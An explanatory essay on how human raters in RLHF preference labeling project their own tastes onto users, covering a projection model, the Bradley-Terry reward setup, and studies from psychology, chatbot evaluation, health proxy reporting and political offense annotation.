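# How preference labeling can correct for raters projecting their own tastes onto users

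## How raters' own tastes enter labels made for other people

Preference labeling is a stage in the training of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A person called a rater reads a question and two or more candidate answers and marks which answer is better. Developers collect many thousands of these marks and use them to train the assistant to give the kind of answers raters prefer. Raters are usually paid to judge answers meant for someone else, the user who asked the question. They seldom meet the user and often cannot tell whether that person wanted a short answer or a thorough one, a warm tone or a dry one. They therefore tend to use their own taste as a guide to the user's, which psychologists call projection.

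Researchers have proposed or tried several labeling protocols to correct for projection. Some projection makes labels better, so whether a protocol helps depends on how projection affects the labels.

### From labels to a reward model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

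Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(score 1 − score 2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The training loss for one labeled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the rater chose. *HPS* (2025), a paper on a preference-training method, gives the full formula. Training reduces the sum of these losses. If 70% of raters choose answer 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which gives answer 1 a probability of 70%.

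The reward model's loss depends on a question, two answers and the rater's choice, with no term for the user. If raters tend to prefer long answers, scores rise with length whether or not users wanted long answers, and the last step of training then makes the assistant wordier. Random mistakes by individual raters mostly cancel over thousands of labels, but a taste the raters share does not, so projection is a more serious problem for a reward model than carelessness of the same size.

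*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential case in which raters labeled outputs for other people. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Most of the prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's test interface. The researchers asked the contractors to do their best to infer the intent of the user who wrote each prompt, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. But they trained the reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer, which is different from what the user intended. The researchers acknowledged that this procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

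Companies still employ raters to judge answers meant for other people. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes teams of full-time raters at the major companies, and Lambert writes in the September 2026 edition of his book that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. He lists as an open question whether such workers, when told to apply a given set of preferences, "follow the instructions or their innate values". AI models now do some of the comparing too, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Companies also ask some users to pick between two answers, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates with ChatGPT. This choice is a first-party rating, meaning a rating from the user who asked the question.

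### A simple model of projection

Raters can produce two kinds of label. An own-preference label says which answer the rater prefers. A user-prediction label says which answer the rater expects the user to prefer, or what rating the user would give. A simple model of the second kind is:

prediction = a × (rater's own rating) + b × (evidence about the user) + noise

The evidence is whatever the rater can see of the user, such as the wording of the question, earlier turns of the conversation, or a stated goal. The weight *a* measures projection. The noise is the rater's inconsistency from one judgment to the next. Treating a rater's own-preference label as the user's verdict is the extreme case, where *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

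Krueger and Clement (1994) explain in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* why *a* should not be 0, building on an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A person's own taste is a sample of one from the population, which is still information, so someone with nothing else to go on does well to guess that others share her tastes. If a woman enjoys Bergman films and her fiancé does not, she can reasonably believe the films are more popular than he believes they are. Krueger and Clement also give an example with four film actors, two of whom 70% of movie-goers like and two of whom 30% like. If tastes for the four are unrelated, 65% of people have a pattern of likes that correlates positively with the actors' real popularity, and only 8% have a pattern that correlates negatively.

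How much weight the rater's taste deserves depends on what else the rater knows. Take ratings on a standardized scale, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the tastes of rater and user correlate at 0.4, and that the evidence equals the user's true rating plus independent noise. The best weights are the ones that make the average squared error of the prediction smallest. Writing ρ for the correlation and *v* for the variance of the noise in the evidence, ordinary regression algebra gives:

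a = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

b = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

| Evidence about the user | Best *a* | Best *b* | Error using both | Error using evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | none | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Noise variance 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

(An error of 1.00 is what a rater would get by guessing the average rating every time.)

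With rough evidence, a protocol that could eliminate projection would raise the error from 0.46 to 0.50, a small but real loss. Too much projection also raises the error. If the weight on the evidence stays at 0.46, a rater who gives her own taste a weight of 0.43, twice the best value, has the same error as a rater who gives it none. Using the rater's own preference in place of the user's rating gives an error of 1.20, which is worse than guessing the average for everybody. Guessing the average is better whenever the two tastes correlate below 0.5.

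A protocol should therefore remove only excess projection, which is any weight on the rater's own preference beyond the amount that makes her predictions most accurate. That useful amount shrinks as the evidence improves, from 0.40 with no evidence to 0.09 with good evidence. If a rater receives the better evidence and weighs it properly but still gives her own taste the old weight of 0.22, her error is about 0.21, slightly worse than if she had relied on the evidence alone.

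The correlation of 0.4 is only an illustration. Estimating the true correlation requires first-party ratings, not just the labels, and it surely differs between, say, the tone of a condolence letter and the layout of a table.

### The evidence on projection and its costs

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave projection its best-known name. Across four studies, people thought their own choices were relatively common and that different choices revealed more about the person who made them. In one sample described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 30% of college students believed that technology-using alien life exists, and those students thought that about 60% of their peers agreed.

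Early researchers treated a gap like that as error. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, instead asked whether projecting less would have made people more accurate. Each subject predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate-school peer, or their own spouse. Hoch then modeled the best weight each subject could have put on their own position, given the other information available, and compared it with the weight they had used.

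Hoch's subjects projected a great deal, but 65% of them would have predicted better by projecting more. The results differed widely by target. Of the subjects predicting consumers, 63% projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting peers and 24% of those predicting spouses. Similarity is part of the explanation, since a person's own attitudes are a better guide to a classmate's than to the average consumer's. The other part is that subjects had trouble identifying other information about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the most reliable cue they had. In the model above, a person who handles evidence badly has noisier evidence, which raises the best value of *a*.

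Contractors who judge answers for strangers most resemble Hoch's subjects who predicted consumers' attitudes, so they are more likely to project too much than too little. But more than a third of those subjects didn't project too much, and telling all of them to disregard their own views would have made those who didn't less accurate. Hoch's percentages also shouldn't be applied directly to preference labeling, because two of his three targets were group averages and all his questions were about attitudes, while a rater has to guess how one person would react to a particular answer.

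Krueger and Clement found that neither a warning about the bias nor feedback reduced unjustified projection. They asked 122 undergraduates at Brown University to agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory and later to estimate what percentage of adults would agree with each. Some students read the warning, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, some got both, and some got neither. To isolate unjustified projection, the researchers correlated each student's own answers with the student's errors (the estimate minus the true percentage). The correlation averaged 0.16, whereas it should be about zero if students project only as much as is justified.

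Marketers who project less of their own taste onto consumers can cut their prediction errors by more than half, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect*. But when their own preferences are vague, as with novel products, trying to avoid the bias can make it larger. Raters' preferences may often be vague too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people who label AI answers often form a preference on the spot, or respond without having one, especially on questions about values. In the projection model, raters have a rating of their own to project. If that rating changes with the wording of the task, raters who are told to set it aside have no stable rating to set aside.

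### Accuracy and agreement

Developers who lack first-party ratings tend to check raters' labels against one another. This measures agreement, but the user needs accuracy, which is how closely the labels match first-party ratings. Raters can agree completely on labels that don't match those ratings at all.

Suppose a user asks why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. She wants a corrected formula that she can paste in right away. One answer gives the formula in a single line. The other explains over six paragraphs how lookup functions work. Three raters who enjoy thorough explanations all choose the long answer, so they agree unanimously on a label that is wrong for this user.

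In the projection model, this can happen systematically. Suppose two raters' tastes correlate at 0.8 with each other, because they were hired from the same pool and trained the same way, but at only 0.4 with the user's. If both label by their own preferences, their labels correlate at 0.80 with each other (agreement) and at 0.40 with the user's tastes (accuracy). Suppose they instead predict the user's preferences, using the best weights for evidence with noise variance 1, and make independent errors in reading that evidence. Agreement then falls to 0.60 while accuracy rises to 0.74, so screening raters by agreement would discard the better labels.

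Studies that collect ratings from both outsiders and the people they are judging for show why accuracy needs to be measured separately. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the majority vote of outside raters with the emotions that people had assigned to their own social media posts. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one chatbot conversation from *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), the user gave the dialogue 1 out of 5 for preference, while three outsiders asked to rate it as if they were the user averaged 3.67. Repeating the same measurement on the same rater does not help either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable, even if the researchers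 meant something else.

### When correction is the right aim

Labels are not always supposed to match the user's taste, though the discussion so far assumes they are. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have, and the rater's own taste means something different in each.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A rater who projects also makes an error here, but it is judged against the designers' opinion, and the designers may overrule any label they dislike. In the evidence role, raters supply information about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what some group of people believes or prefers. In the authority role, raters are a representative sample of the public and have standing to decide how the system should behave, so a protocol that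 corrected for their own preferences would alter a decision that is theirs to make.

Correcting labels towards the user therefore makes sense only when raters serve as evidence about preferences and those preferences are the user's. It does not make sense for a medication dose, because a user's satisfaction has no bearing on whether the number is right. Nor does it make sense for deciding whether an assistant should take a stance on a contested election, which Coyne would leave to public authority. User-prediction labels seem best suited to tone, length and level of detail, though even here he gives the designers a strong claim because he thinks a company has a right to decide how its product talks. He does allow a mixed arrangement in which raters contribute knowledge of customers that the designers lack. This arrangement is coherent when the designers want to track someone else's preferences,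 because the raters' task then follows the rules of the evidence role.

Real projects mix these roles. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also told the contractors they hired to infer the user's intent. A rater who thinks the user wants brevity and the researchers want thoroughness has no right answer to give. Coyne suspects that such unclear instructions partly explain the low agreement common in the field, and he recommends giving each quality of an answer its own raters, instructions and checks.

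His scheme also points to an alternative to prediction. Raters can be evidence about users' preferences either because they are good at detecting what others want or because they resemble the users. If a pool of raters mirrors the users, labels based on the raters' own preferences will give roughly the right overall shares. For example, if 40% of users like short answers, about 40% of raters will too. That may be enough for a developer who wants only the average, and raters don't have to guess what anyone else wants. But the labels will not show which users are the 40%, so an assistant meant to give short answers to the people who want them needs labels that track individual users' preferences.

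### Four families of correction

When labels are meant to reflect the user's preference, the proposed corrections are of four kinds. The first is to have raters predict the user's rating instead of giving their own, sometimes recording both for comparison. The second is to give raters the user's stated goals, which makes the evidence about the user less noisy and the rater's own taste less useful as a guide. The third is to check or adjust raters' labels against users' own ratings, given immediately or after they have seen how the advice worked out. The fourth is to pay raters according to how accurate their predictions are.

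## Asking raters to predict the user's rating

The easiest way to correct for projection is to keep the same raters and answers but ask what the user would think instead of what the rater thinks. But wordings that look nearly interchangeable can require raters to judge quite different things, and developers can use the user's own rating to disprove only some of the resulting labels.

| Wording | What the rater reports | What could show the label is wrong |
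|---|---|---|
| "Which do you prefer?" | Her own preference | Nothing |
| "Imagine you are the user. Which do you prefer?" | Her reaction in an imagined situation | Nothing, strictly speaking |
| "Which would this user prefer?" | A prediction of one choice | The user's choice |
| "What rating will this user give?" | A prediction of a number | The user's rating |
| "What share of users would prefer A?" | An estimate about a population | The choices of many users |

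### What each wording asks for

Asking "Which do you prefer?" records the rater's own preference. The rater can answer carelessly or dishonestly, but a user preferring the other answer doesn't show that the rater made a mistake. This wording suits a project whose raters represent the public or closely resemble the users. The developer makes a mistake if they later treat the rater's label as the user's verdict.

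In their 2022 instructions, the InstructGPT researchers asked contractors to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt. This asks less of raters than predicting which answer the user would choose. A rater can correctly infer that a user wants her spreadsheet formula fixed and still choose a six-paragraph answer over a shorter one, because both fix the formula and the rater likes explanations. An instruction to infer intent doesn't specify whose taste should decide between two answers that both meet the user's need.

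Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, used the "imagine" wording to evaluate emotional-support chatbots. They asked annotators to imagine being the help-seeker and to rate each response from 1 to 5 on questions such as how skillfully it could comfort "you". An annotator who finds pep talks irritating can follow this instruction perfectly and still mark down a pep talk that the real help-seeker would have welcomed.

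Developers can collect user-prediction labels by asking raters a third-person question, such as "Which would this user prefer?" This is the easiest kind of prediction to adopt because raters still choose between two answers and developers can train a reward model on the labels as before.

Asking raters to predict the user's rating lets them indicate how much the user will like each answer. They can say, for example, that she will like both but one slightly more. But they also have to guess how generous she is with ratings, because some people rarely give a 5 and others almost always do. If a rater predicts ratings for both answers, the developer can subtract one from the other, which removes most of the effect of that guess.

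Raters can also estimate what share of users would prefer an answer, instead of predicting one user's rating. Wang and colleagues also asked their annotators how many people would find that a response could help them, on a five-step scale from nobody to everybody. For a related task, they used a dataset of moral rules in which annotators had estimated what proportion of the world's population would agree with each rule. They converted those estimates into training labels, so that a rule with an estimate of 70% was labeled acceptable with probability 0.7. A developer could do the same with pairs of answers. A single estimate that 70% of users would prefer answer 1 implies a score gap of 0.85 between the answers, which a reward model would otherwise have to learn from many raters' split votes.

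But one person's estimate of a share is a poor substitute for a vote if it leans towards her own opinion. Krueger and Clement's students estimated shares too, and they projected more than was justified, even after a warning. Wang and colleagues did not check their annotators' answers against real help-seekers.

Their results suggest that the question's wording can affect which system appears better. One version of their chatbot was trained on the proportion of experts who found a response acceptable. It scored slightly below the original on overall quality when annotators imagined being the help-seeker (2.57 against 2.60), but slightly above it on the share question (2.75 against 2.69). These gaps are small enough to be noise, and overall quality isn't quite the same as broad appeal.

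### Imagining and forecasting

The instruction "Imagine you are the user" is ambiguous. A rater may picture herself in the user's situation but keep her own tastes. If her own spreadsheet had broken, she would want to understand why, so she chooses the long explanation. Her label still records her own preference, only under slightly different circumstances. She may instead try to adopt the user's tastes too, but the instruction doesn't explain how to work out what those are. Under either reading, her own reaction is the easiest thing to consult, so she could plausibly end up projecting her tastes onto the user.

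A developer can compare a rater's prediction with the rating the user gives. If she predicts a 4 and the user gives a 2, she was wrong by 2 points. After enough predictions, the developer can check whether her errors lean towards her own preferences, as Krueger and Clement did with their students. A rater can project just as much when she predicts, but the developer can then measure the excess projection and correct for it. Paying raters for accuracy also requires predictions that can be scored.

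How easily a developer can check a rater's forecast depends on how the question is worded. A single user's choice can show whether a prediction of that choice was right, but it can't show whether 70% of users would prefer answer 1. By the usual sampling formula, about 80 users would have to judge the same pair to measure a share near 70% to within 10 percentage points. Alternatively, the developer can pool many pairs and check whether users chose answer 1 about 70% of the time when raters estimated 70%.

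Asking raters to predict the user's preference may also change their labels less than expected. Suppose a rater has to pick one of two answers and knows nothing about the user. If people's tastes correlate positively, her best guess is that the user prefers the same answer she does. She should then give the same label whether she is asked "Which do you prefer?" or "Which would this user prefer?", unless she has reason to think her taste is unusual.

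The projection model shows how much evidence about the user adds. Let *r* be the correlation between the rater's judgment of how much better one answer is and the user's own judgment. If both follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the chance that they choose the same answer is:

P(same choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

If a rater's tastes have the illustrative correlation of 0.4 with the user's, she matches the user 63% of the time by choosing her own favorite. If she also has evidence with noise variance 1 and weighs it optimally, *r* rises to 0.74 and she matches the user 76% of the time. All of that gain comes from the evidence, and asking her to predict the user's rating helps because she then knows to use it.

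With a numerical prediction, however, the rater can express doubt by moving towards the average. In the projection model, this alone makes her prediction more accurate than her own rating would be. So changing the question's wording could help even if she learns nothing new about the user, as long as she realizes how uncertain she should be.

### Outsiders judging as if they were the users

Numaya and colleagues provide one of the more direct checks of the "imagine" wording for chatbots, because they also have the users' own ratings of the same conversations. They recruited 39 crowd workers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to talk with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. In 157 empathetic dialogues, the worker described an emotional experience and the chatbot listened sympathetically. In another 157 informational dialogues, the worker explored an assigned topic, such as the piano,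 with a chatbot that could draw on reference material. The researchers told the chatbot to match the worker's style, told it to use a different style, or gave it no instruction about style. After about 20 messages, the worker rated the conversation from 1 to 5 on preference, consistency, similarity of style, and either empathy or engagingness.

Three outsiders then rated each dialogue in a subset of 96. The researchers described the setting to them, told them to judge as if they were the users, and averaged their scores. They named the resulting dataset DUO.

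| | Empathetic dialogues | Informational dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues that outsiders rated | 50 | 46 |
| Outsiders' preference ratings and users' preference ratings | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Outsiders' consistency ratings and users' preference ratings | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.47 |
| Outsiders' style ratings and users' style ratings | −0.28 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
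| Agreement among outsiders on preference | 0.20 | 0.11 |

(The middle three rows are rank correlations. The last row is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.)

These are weak correlations for labels meant to stand in for the user's opinion. In the informational dialogues, outsiders' ratings of the chatbot's consistency correlated with users' preferences at 0.47, compared with 0.35 when outsiders judged preference from the user's position. The researchers did not test whether this difference is reliable, and with 46 dialogues it may not be. But the result suggests that asking raters about something visible in the transcript can be as useful as asking them to imagine being someone else.

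The style ratings may help to explain the poor results. Users who felt that the chatbot's style matched their own tended to like the conversation, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings. Outsiders could not tell when users felt that way. In one dialogue about preparing taxes, the user rated the similarity of style 2 out of 5, while the outsiders rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user began formally and felt pushed to adapt to a casual chatbot, whereas the outsiders noticed how alike the two sounded by the end. If so, the user was reacting to an effort that is hard to see in the transcript.

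These correlations are imprecise because the study used so few dialogues. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.15 to 0.4 for empathetic dialogues and from 0.05 to 0.6 for informational ones, which overlap too much to show that informational conversations are easier to judge. The researchers also picked dialogues evenly across the users' style ratings. This probably gave the informational sample a wider spread of liked and disliked conversations than users normally produce, which tends to raise a correlation.

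The raters' task was also hard. They gave each conversation a single score, so one rater might have reacted to the opening and another to the end, which the researchers suggest as a reason for the low agreement. The session was designed to take about 20 minutes for 10 dialogues, or two minutes each. The preference question still read "Was the dialogue preferable for you?", so raters had to remember that "you" meant someone else.

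Low agreement matters because it limits how well even the average of three raters can predict anything. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be with the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. It gives about 0.2 for the empathetic dialogues and about 0.7 for the informational ones. These estimates are very rough because they combine two uncertain numbers, but they suggest that more raters per dialogue might help a lot with informational conversations, where the raters' separate tastes and lapses would average out. In the empathetic ones, the raters' shared view seems to have had little to do with what users felt, and adding raters would not fix that.

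DUO cannot show whether the "imagine" wording is better or worse than the alternatives, because the researchers gave all the outsiders the same instruction and did not ask anyone for an own-preference label. It contains ratings of single conversations, while most reward models learn from comparisons between two answers. Its open-ended chats also leave out practical requests like the spreadsheet question, where the user's goal may be easier to infer.

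### Imagining another person compared with asking

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested more directly whether imagining oneself in another person's position improves predictions. They ran 25 experiments in which they told some participants to do this. When they described such experiments to 336 people beforehand, 68% expected the instruction to make participants more accurate.

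In 15 experiments on reading strangers' faces, postures, smiles and lies, imagining the other person's perspective made participants somewhat less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nine other experiments are closer to preference labeling. In most of these, participants predicted how a romantic partner, or a stranger they had just met, would rate activities, films, jokes, videos, art or statements of opinion. The control group used whatever strategy they liked or received no advice. In the opinion experiments, the imagining group was told to picture being their partner and answer each statement from that position.

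Imagining didn't help here either. The average error was slightly larger, by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). There was no significant difference in the correlation with the other person's ratings or in the number of exactly correct predictions.

Eyal and colleagues did not find that asking people to imagine being someone else makes them project more, although the wording of the instruction permits it. Participants who imagined being the other person projected slightly less than the control group, but the difference was not significant. In one experiment with couples, the instruction reduced the correlation between people's predictions and their own opinions from 0.57 to 0.37. The correlation between their predictions and their partners' real opinions hardly changed (0.48 and 0.46), although people given the instruction got about one more statement exactly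 right out of 21. They seem to have replaced their own views with guesses that were, on the whole, no more accurate.

The results of these experiments suggest leaving "put yourself in the user's shoes" out of a prediction question. Because both groups were making predictions, the results provide much less evidence about whether a prediction question is better than "Which do you prefer?".

They also give a rough idea of how well people predict strangers' tastes. Without the instruction, participants' predictions for people they had just met correlated with the real ratings at 0.40 for films, 0.35 for art, 0.19 for videos, 0.16 for jokes and 0.07 for opinions. The DUO correlations fall inside this range, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because Eyal and colleagues calculated a correlation for each participant across many items. Even so, the comparison makes DUO look less like an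 unusually bad result.

The final experiment also tested asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how much their partner would agree with 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, without using the numerical scale.

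| Instruction | Correlation with partner's ratings | Exactly right (of 20) | Predictor's guess at number right | Correlation with predictor's own opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use any strategy | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 0.35 |
| Imagine the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 0.37 |
| Ask about the even-numbered half | 0.65 | 7.4 | 14.5 | 0.49 |
| Ask about the odd-numbered half | 0.66 | 6.4 | 13.5 | 0.44 |
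| Ask about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.53 |

Asking worked much better than imagining, but people who asked about half the statements became more accurate only on that half. The researchers had chosen statements that were mostly unrelated, so learning what a partner thought about one revealed little about the rest. Similarly, a rater who learns that a user wants short answers has learned little about whether she wants a warm tone.

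All the predictors greatly overestimated how many predictions they had right, and their confidence was nearly unrelated to their accuracy. A developer may therefore gain little by keeping only the labels that raters feel sure about.

The last column shows a risk in measuring projection by how closely raters' predictions match their own opinions. The people who asked about every statement made the most accurate predictions, and their predictions were also the most similar to their own opinions, presumably because couples agree about a lot and accurate predictions reflect that. A developer who penalized raters for predicting that users share their tastes would have penalized the best predictors in this experiment.

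### Evidence from health questionnaires

Health researchers face a similar problem. When a patient is too ill or confused to fill in a questionnaire, a relative or carer fills it in as a proxy. The proxy can answer as the patient would, or give their own view of the patient. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* explains that American and European drug regulators often recognize only the first approach, although researchers use both.

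The EQ-5D, a widely used measure of health-related quality of life, has two versions for proxies. Proxies give their own rating of the patient's health in one and predict the patient's rating in the other. In *How are you doing in the eyes of your spouse?*, Tol, Kuipers and colleagues (2021) compared both with patients' own answers. They recruited 120 patients without cognitive impairment at a Dutch orthopedic clinic, and the partner, relative or friend who had come with them. The patients described their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and the researchers converted the answers into a score where 1 means full health. Each proxy completed both versions in random order, separately from the patient.

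| | Patient's own answer | Proxy predicting the patient's answer | Proxy's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean health score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Match with patient's health score | – | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Mean overall rating (0 to 100) | 69.7 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Match with patient's overall rating | – | 0.64 | 0.53 |

(The match is an intraclass correlation, which falls when two people's scores differ in level as well as when they rise and fall differently. A perfect match is 1.)

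Asking for a prediction gave a somewhat better match on both measures, and Tol and colleagues recommend that version. The advantage is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the health score overlap heavily (0.52 to 0.75 for predictions and 0.41 to 0.70 for proxies' own views) and the researchers did not report a test of the difference. Proxies underestimated patients' health whichever question they answered, and neither version was clearly better on the five separate dimensions. Every proxy also answered both questions, one right after the other, and may have carried some of their first answers over to the second, which could have reduced the difference between the versions.

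Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, found a larger difference among people with dementia. They combined 96 studies that reported average quality-of-life scores from both patients and proxies. The proxies' average differed from the patients' by 0.53 standard deviations when proxies gave their own view and by 0.25 when they answered as the patient would, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

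The 96 studies provide more data than Tol and colleagues had, but a weaker comparison. Only two of them used both questions, so most of the comparison is between studies with different patients and questionnaires. On one common questionnaire, the gap on most individual topics was smaller when proxies gave their own view, although the figures for predictions came from a single study. A small gap between averages also doesn't show that individual predictions are accurate. If half the proxies guess too high and half too low by the same amount, the gap is zero even though every prediction is wrong.

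Preference labeling differs from these studies in two ways. Most of the proxies were relatives or others close to the patient, so they had far more evidence than a rater who sees one question from a stranger. And a proxy who gives her own view is still judging the patient's health, not reporting what she would want for herself. The closest labeling question is "Which answer is better for this user?", which already directs the rater's attention to the user. Switching from "Which do you prefer?" to asking raters to predict the user's rating is a bigger change and could have a bigger effect, but we can't tell from the health studies how big.

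### Testing the wordings against one another

None of the studies above randomly assigned chatbot raters to either give their own preference or predict the user's rating, and then checked both against users' own ratings. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, since raters would see the same conversations and differ only in the question they were asked. Assigning each rater one question would be better than having everyone answer both, because one answer could influence the other, as may have happened in the EQ-5D study.

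DUO could supply the conversations. It has users' own ratings for 314 dialogues, of which outsiders rated only 96. By a standard approximation, a little over 300 dialogues per wording would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy as large as that between correlations of 0.14 and 0.35. Having three outsiders rate each of the 314 dialogues under each of two wordings would cost about $940 at the rate Numaya and colleagues paid, which was $5 for 10 dialogues.

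An experiment on DUO would test only numerical ratings. Testing forced choices would need new data in which users had picked between two answers. Those conversations should range from ones that reveal almost nothing about the user to ones that reveal a good deal. If the projection model is roughly right, the two wordings will give nearly identical choices when raters know nothing about the user, and the prediction wording will do better as the evidence about the user improves.

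## Recording the rater's own preference beside the prediction

A developer who replaces "Which do you prefer?" with "Which would this user prefer?" no longer learns what the rater prefers. Asking both questions about each item takes longer, but it lets the developer measure projection instead of hoping the new wording reduced it.

### What the second answer adds

Suppose a rater predicts that the user with the broken spreadsheet formula would give the six-paragraph explanation a 5 out of 7. If she would give it a 7 herself, her enthusiasm may have raised the prediction, and if she would give it a 3, her dislike may have lowered it. The developer can't tell which case applies if she records only the prediction.

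With both answers, the developer can also compare each kind of label with users' ratings of the same items to see whether the prediction question was worth asking. If the raters come from several groups, the developer can check what other groups predict about one group against that group's own answers.

The drawback is that one rating can influence the other. A rater who has just given a response a 7 may start from that 7 when she predicts the user's rating, which would increase projection. Or she may assume the two ratings are supposed to differ, and exaggerate the difference. Asking for the prediction first protects the label the developer will train on, but her own rating may then drift towards the prediction.

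Developers can randomize the order of the two questions and have some raters answer only the prediction question. If those raters predict users' ratings better than the raters who answer both, asking raters for their own preference is making their predictions less accurate.

### Predicting what other political groups find offensive

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues asked Americans to judge political comments for themselves and on behalf of people with different politics. Researchers call the second task vicarious annotation. The comments came from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. The main sample had 1,110 comments, chosen to include some that automatic filters agreed on and some they disagreed on. The researchers added 600 comments containing the word "gun" and 600 containing "abortion".

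About 20 crowd workers labeled each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. They reported how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it. The researchers took the majority verdict of each group and compared verdicts using Cohen's kappa. The results for the main sample were:

| Predictors and target group | Predictors' own answers and target's answers | Predictions and target's answers |
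|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Democrats predicting independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Republicans predicting independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The predictions were hardly better than the predictors' own answers. Both columns average 0.39, and they differ by at most 0.04 in any row, which could easily be noise (a kappa from 1,110 comments has a standard error of roughly 0.03). A developer who wanted to know what Republicans found offensive would have done about as well by asking Democrats what they themselves found offensive as by asking them to predict Republicans' answers. This fits the projection model, since a rater who knows only someone's party has weak evidence about that person's views and should often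 give the same answer to both questions.

Weerasooriya and colleagues describe Republicans as the worst predictors. Republicans did predict Democrats' answers less accurately than independents did, and independents' answers less accurately than Democrats did. But their own answers were also further from those groups' answers, and when predicting Democrats, they improved on their own answers as much as any other group did. Without the raters' own answers, it would be easy to mistake a difference in taste for a lack of insight.

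The study also found that two groups can agree about what would offend a third and still predict its answers poorly. Democrats and independents agreed at 0.49 about what Republicans would find offensive, more than any other pair in the main sample, but their predictions matched Republicans' answers at only 0.37 and 0.35. On the abortion comments, Republicans and independents agreed at 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, but neither group's predictions matched Democrats' answers better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00).

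The gun comments are harder to interpret. Nearly every kappa for them is close to zero, even between Democrats' and independents' own answers. The topic may be divisive enough to explain this, but careless labeling would produce the same pattern.

### Which groups predict others best

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, reanalyzed 2,338 comments from this dataset, including those on guns and abortion. They used several measures of how well the predicted answers matched the actual ones. One, voting agreement, takes the most common answer in each group and calculates Krippendorff's alpha between the groups. Another compares individual raters across groups and also corrects for chance. The last column below shows how much the target group's members agreed with each other when reporting their own reactions.

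| Predictors and target group | Match between most popular answers | Match between individuals | Agreement within target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Democrats predicting independents | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
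| Republicans predicting independents | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Independents were the best predictors of both parties, and Democrats were the worst predictors of both other groups. This conflicts with the earlier finding about Republicans. The two papers use different statistics, but the added comments probably contribute to the conflict too. On the abortion comments, Weerasooriya and colleagues found that Republicans' predictions of independents matched at 0.18 and Democrats' at −0.04. The best predictors may therefore differ by subject.

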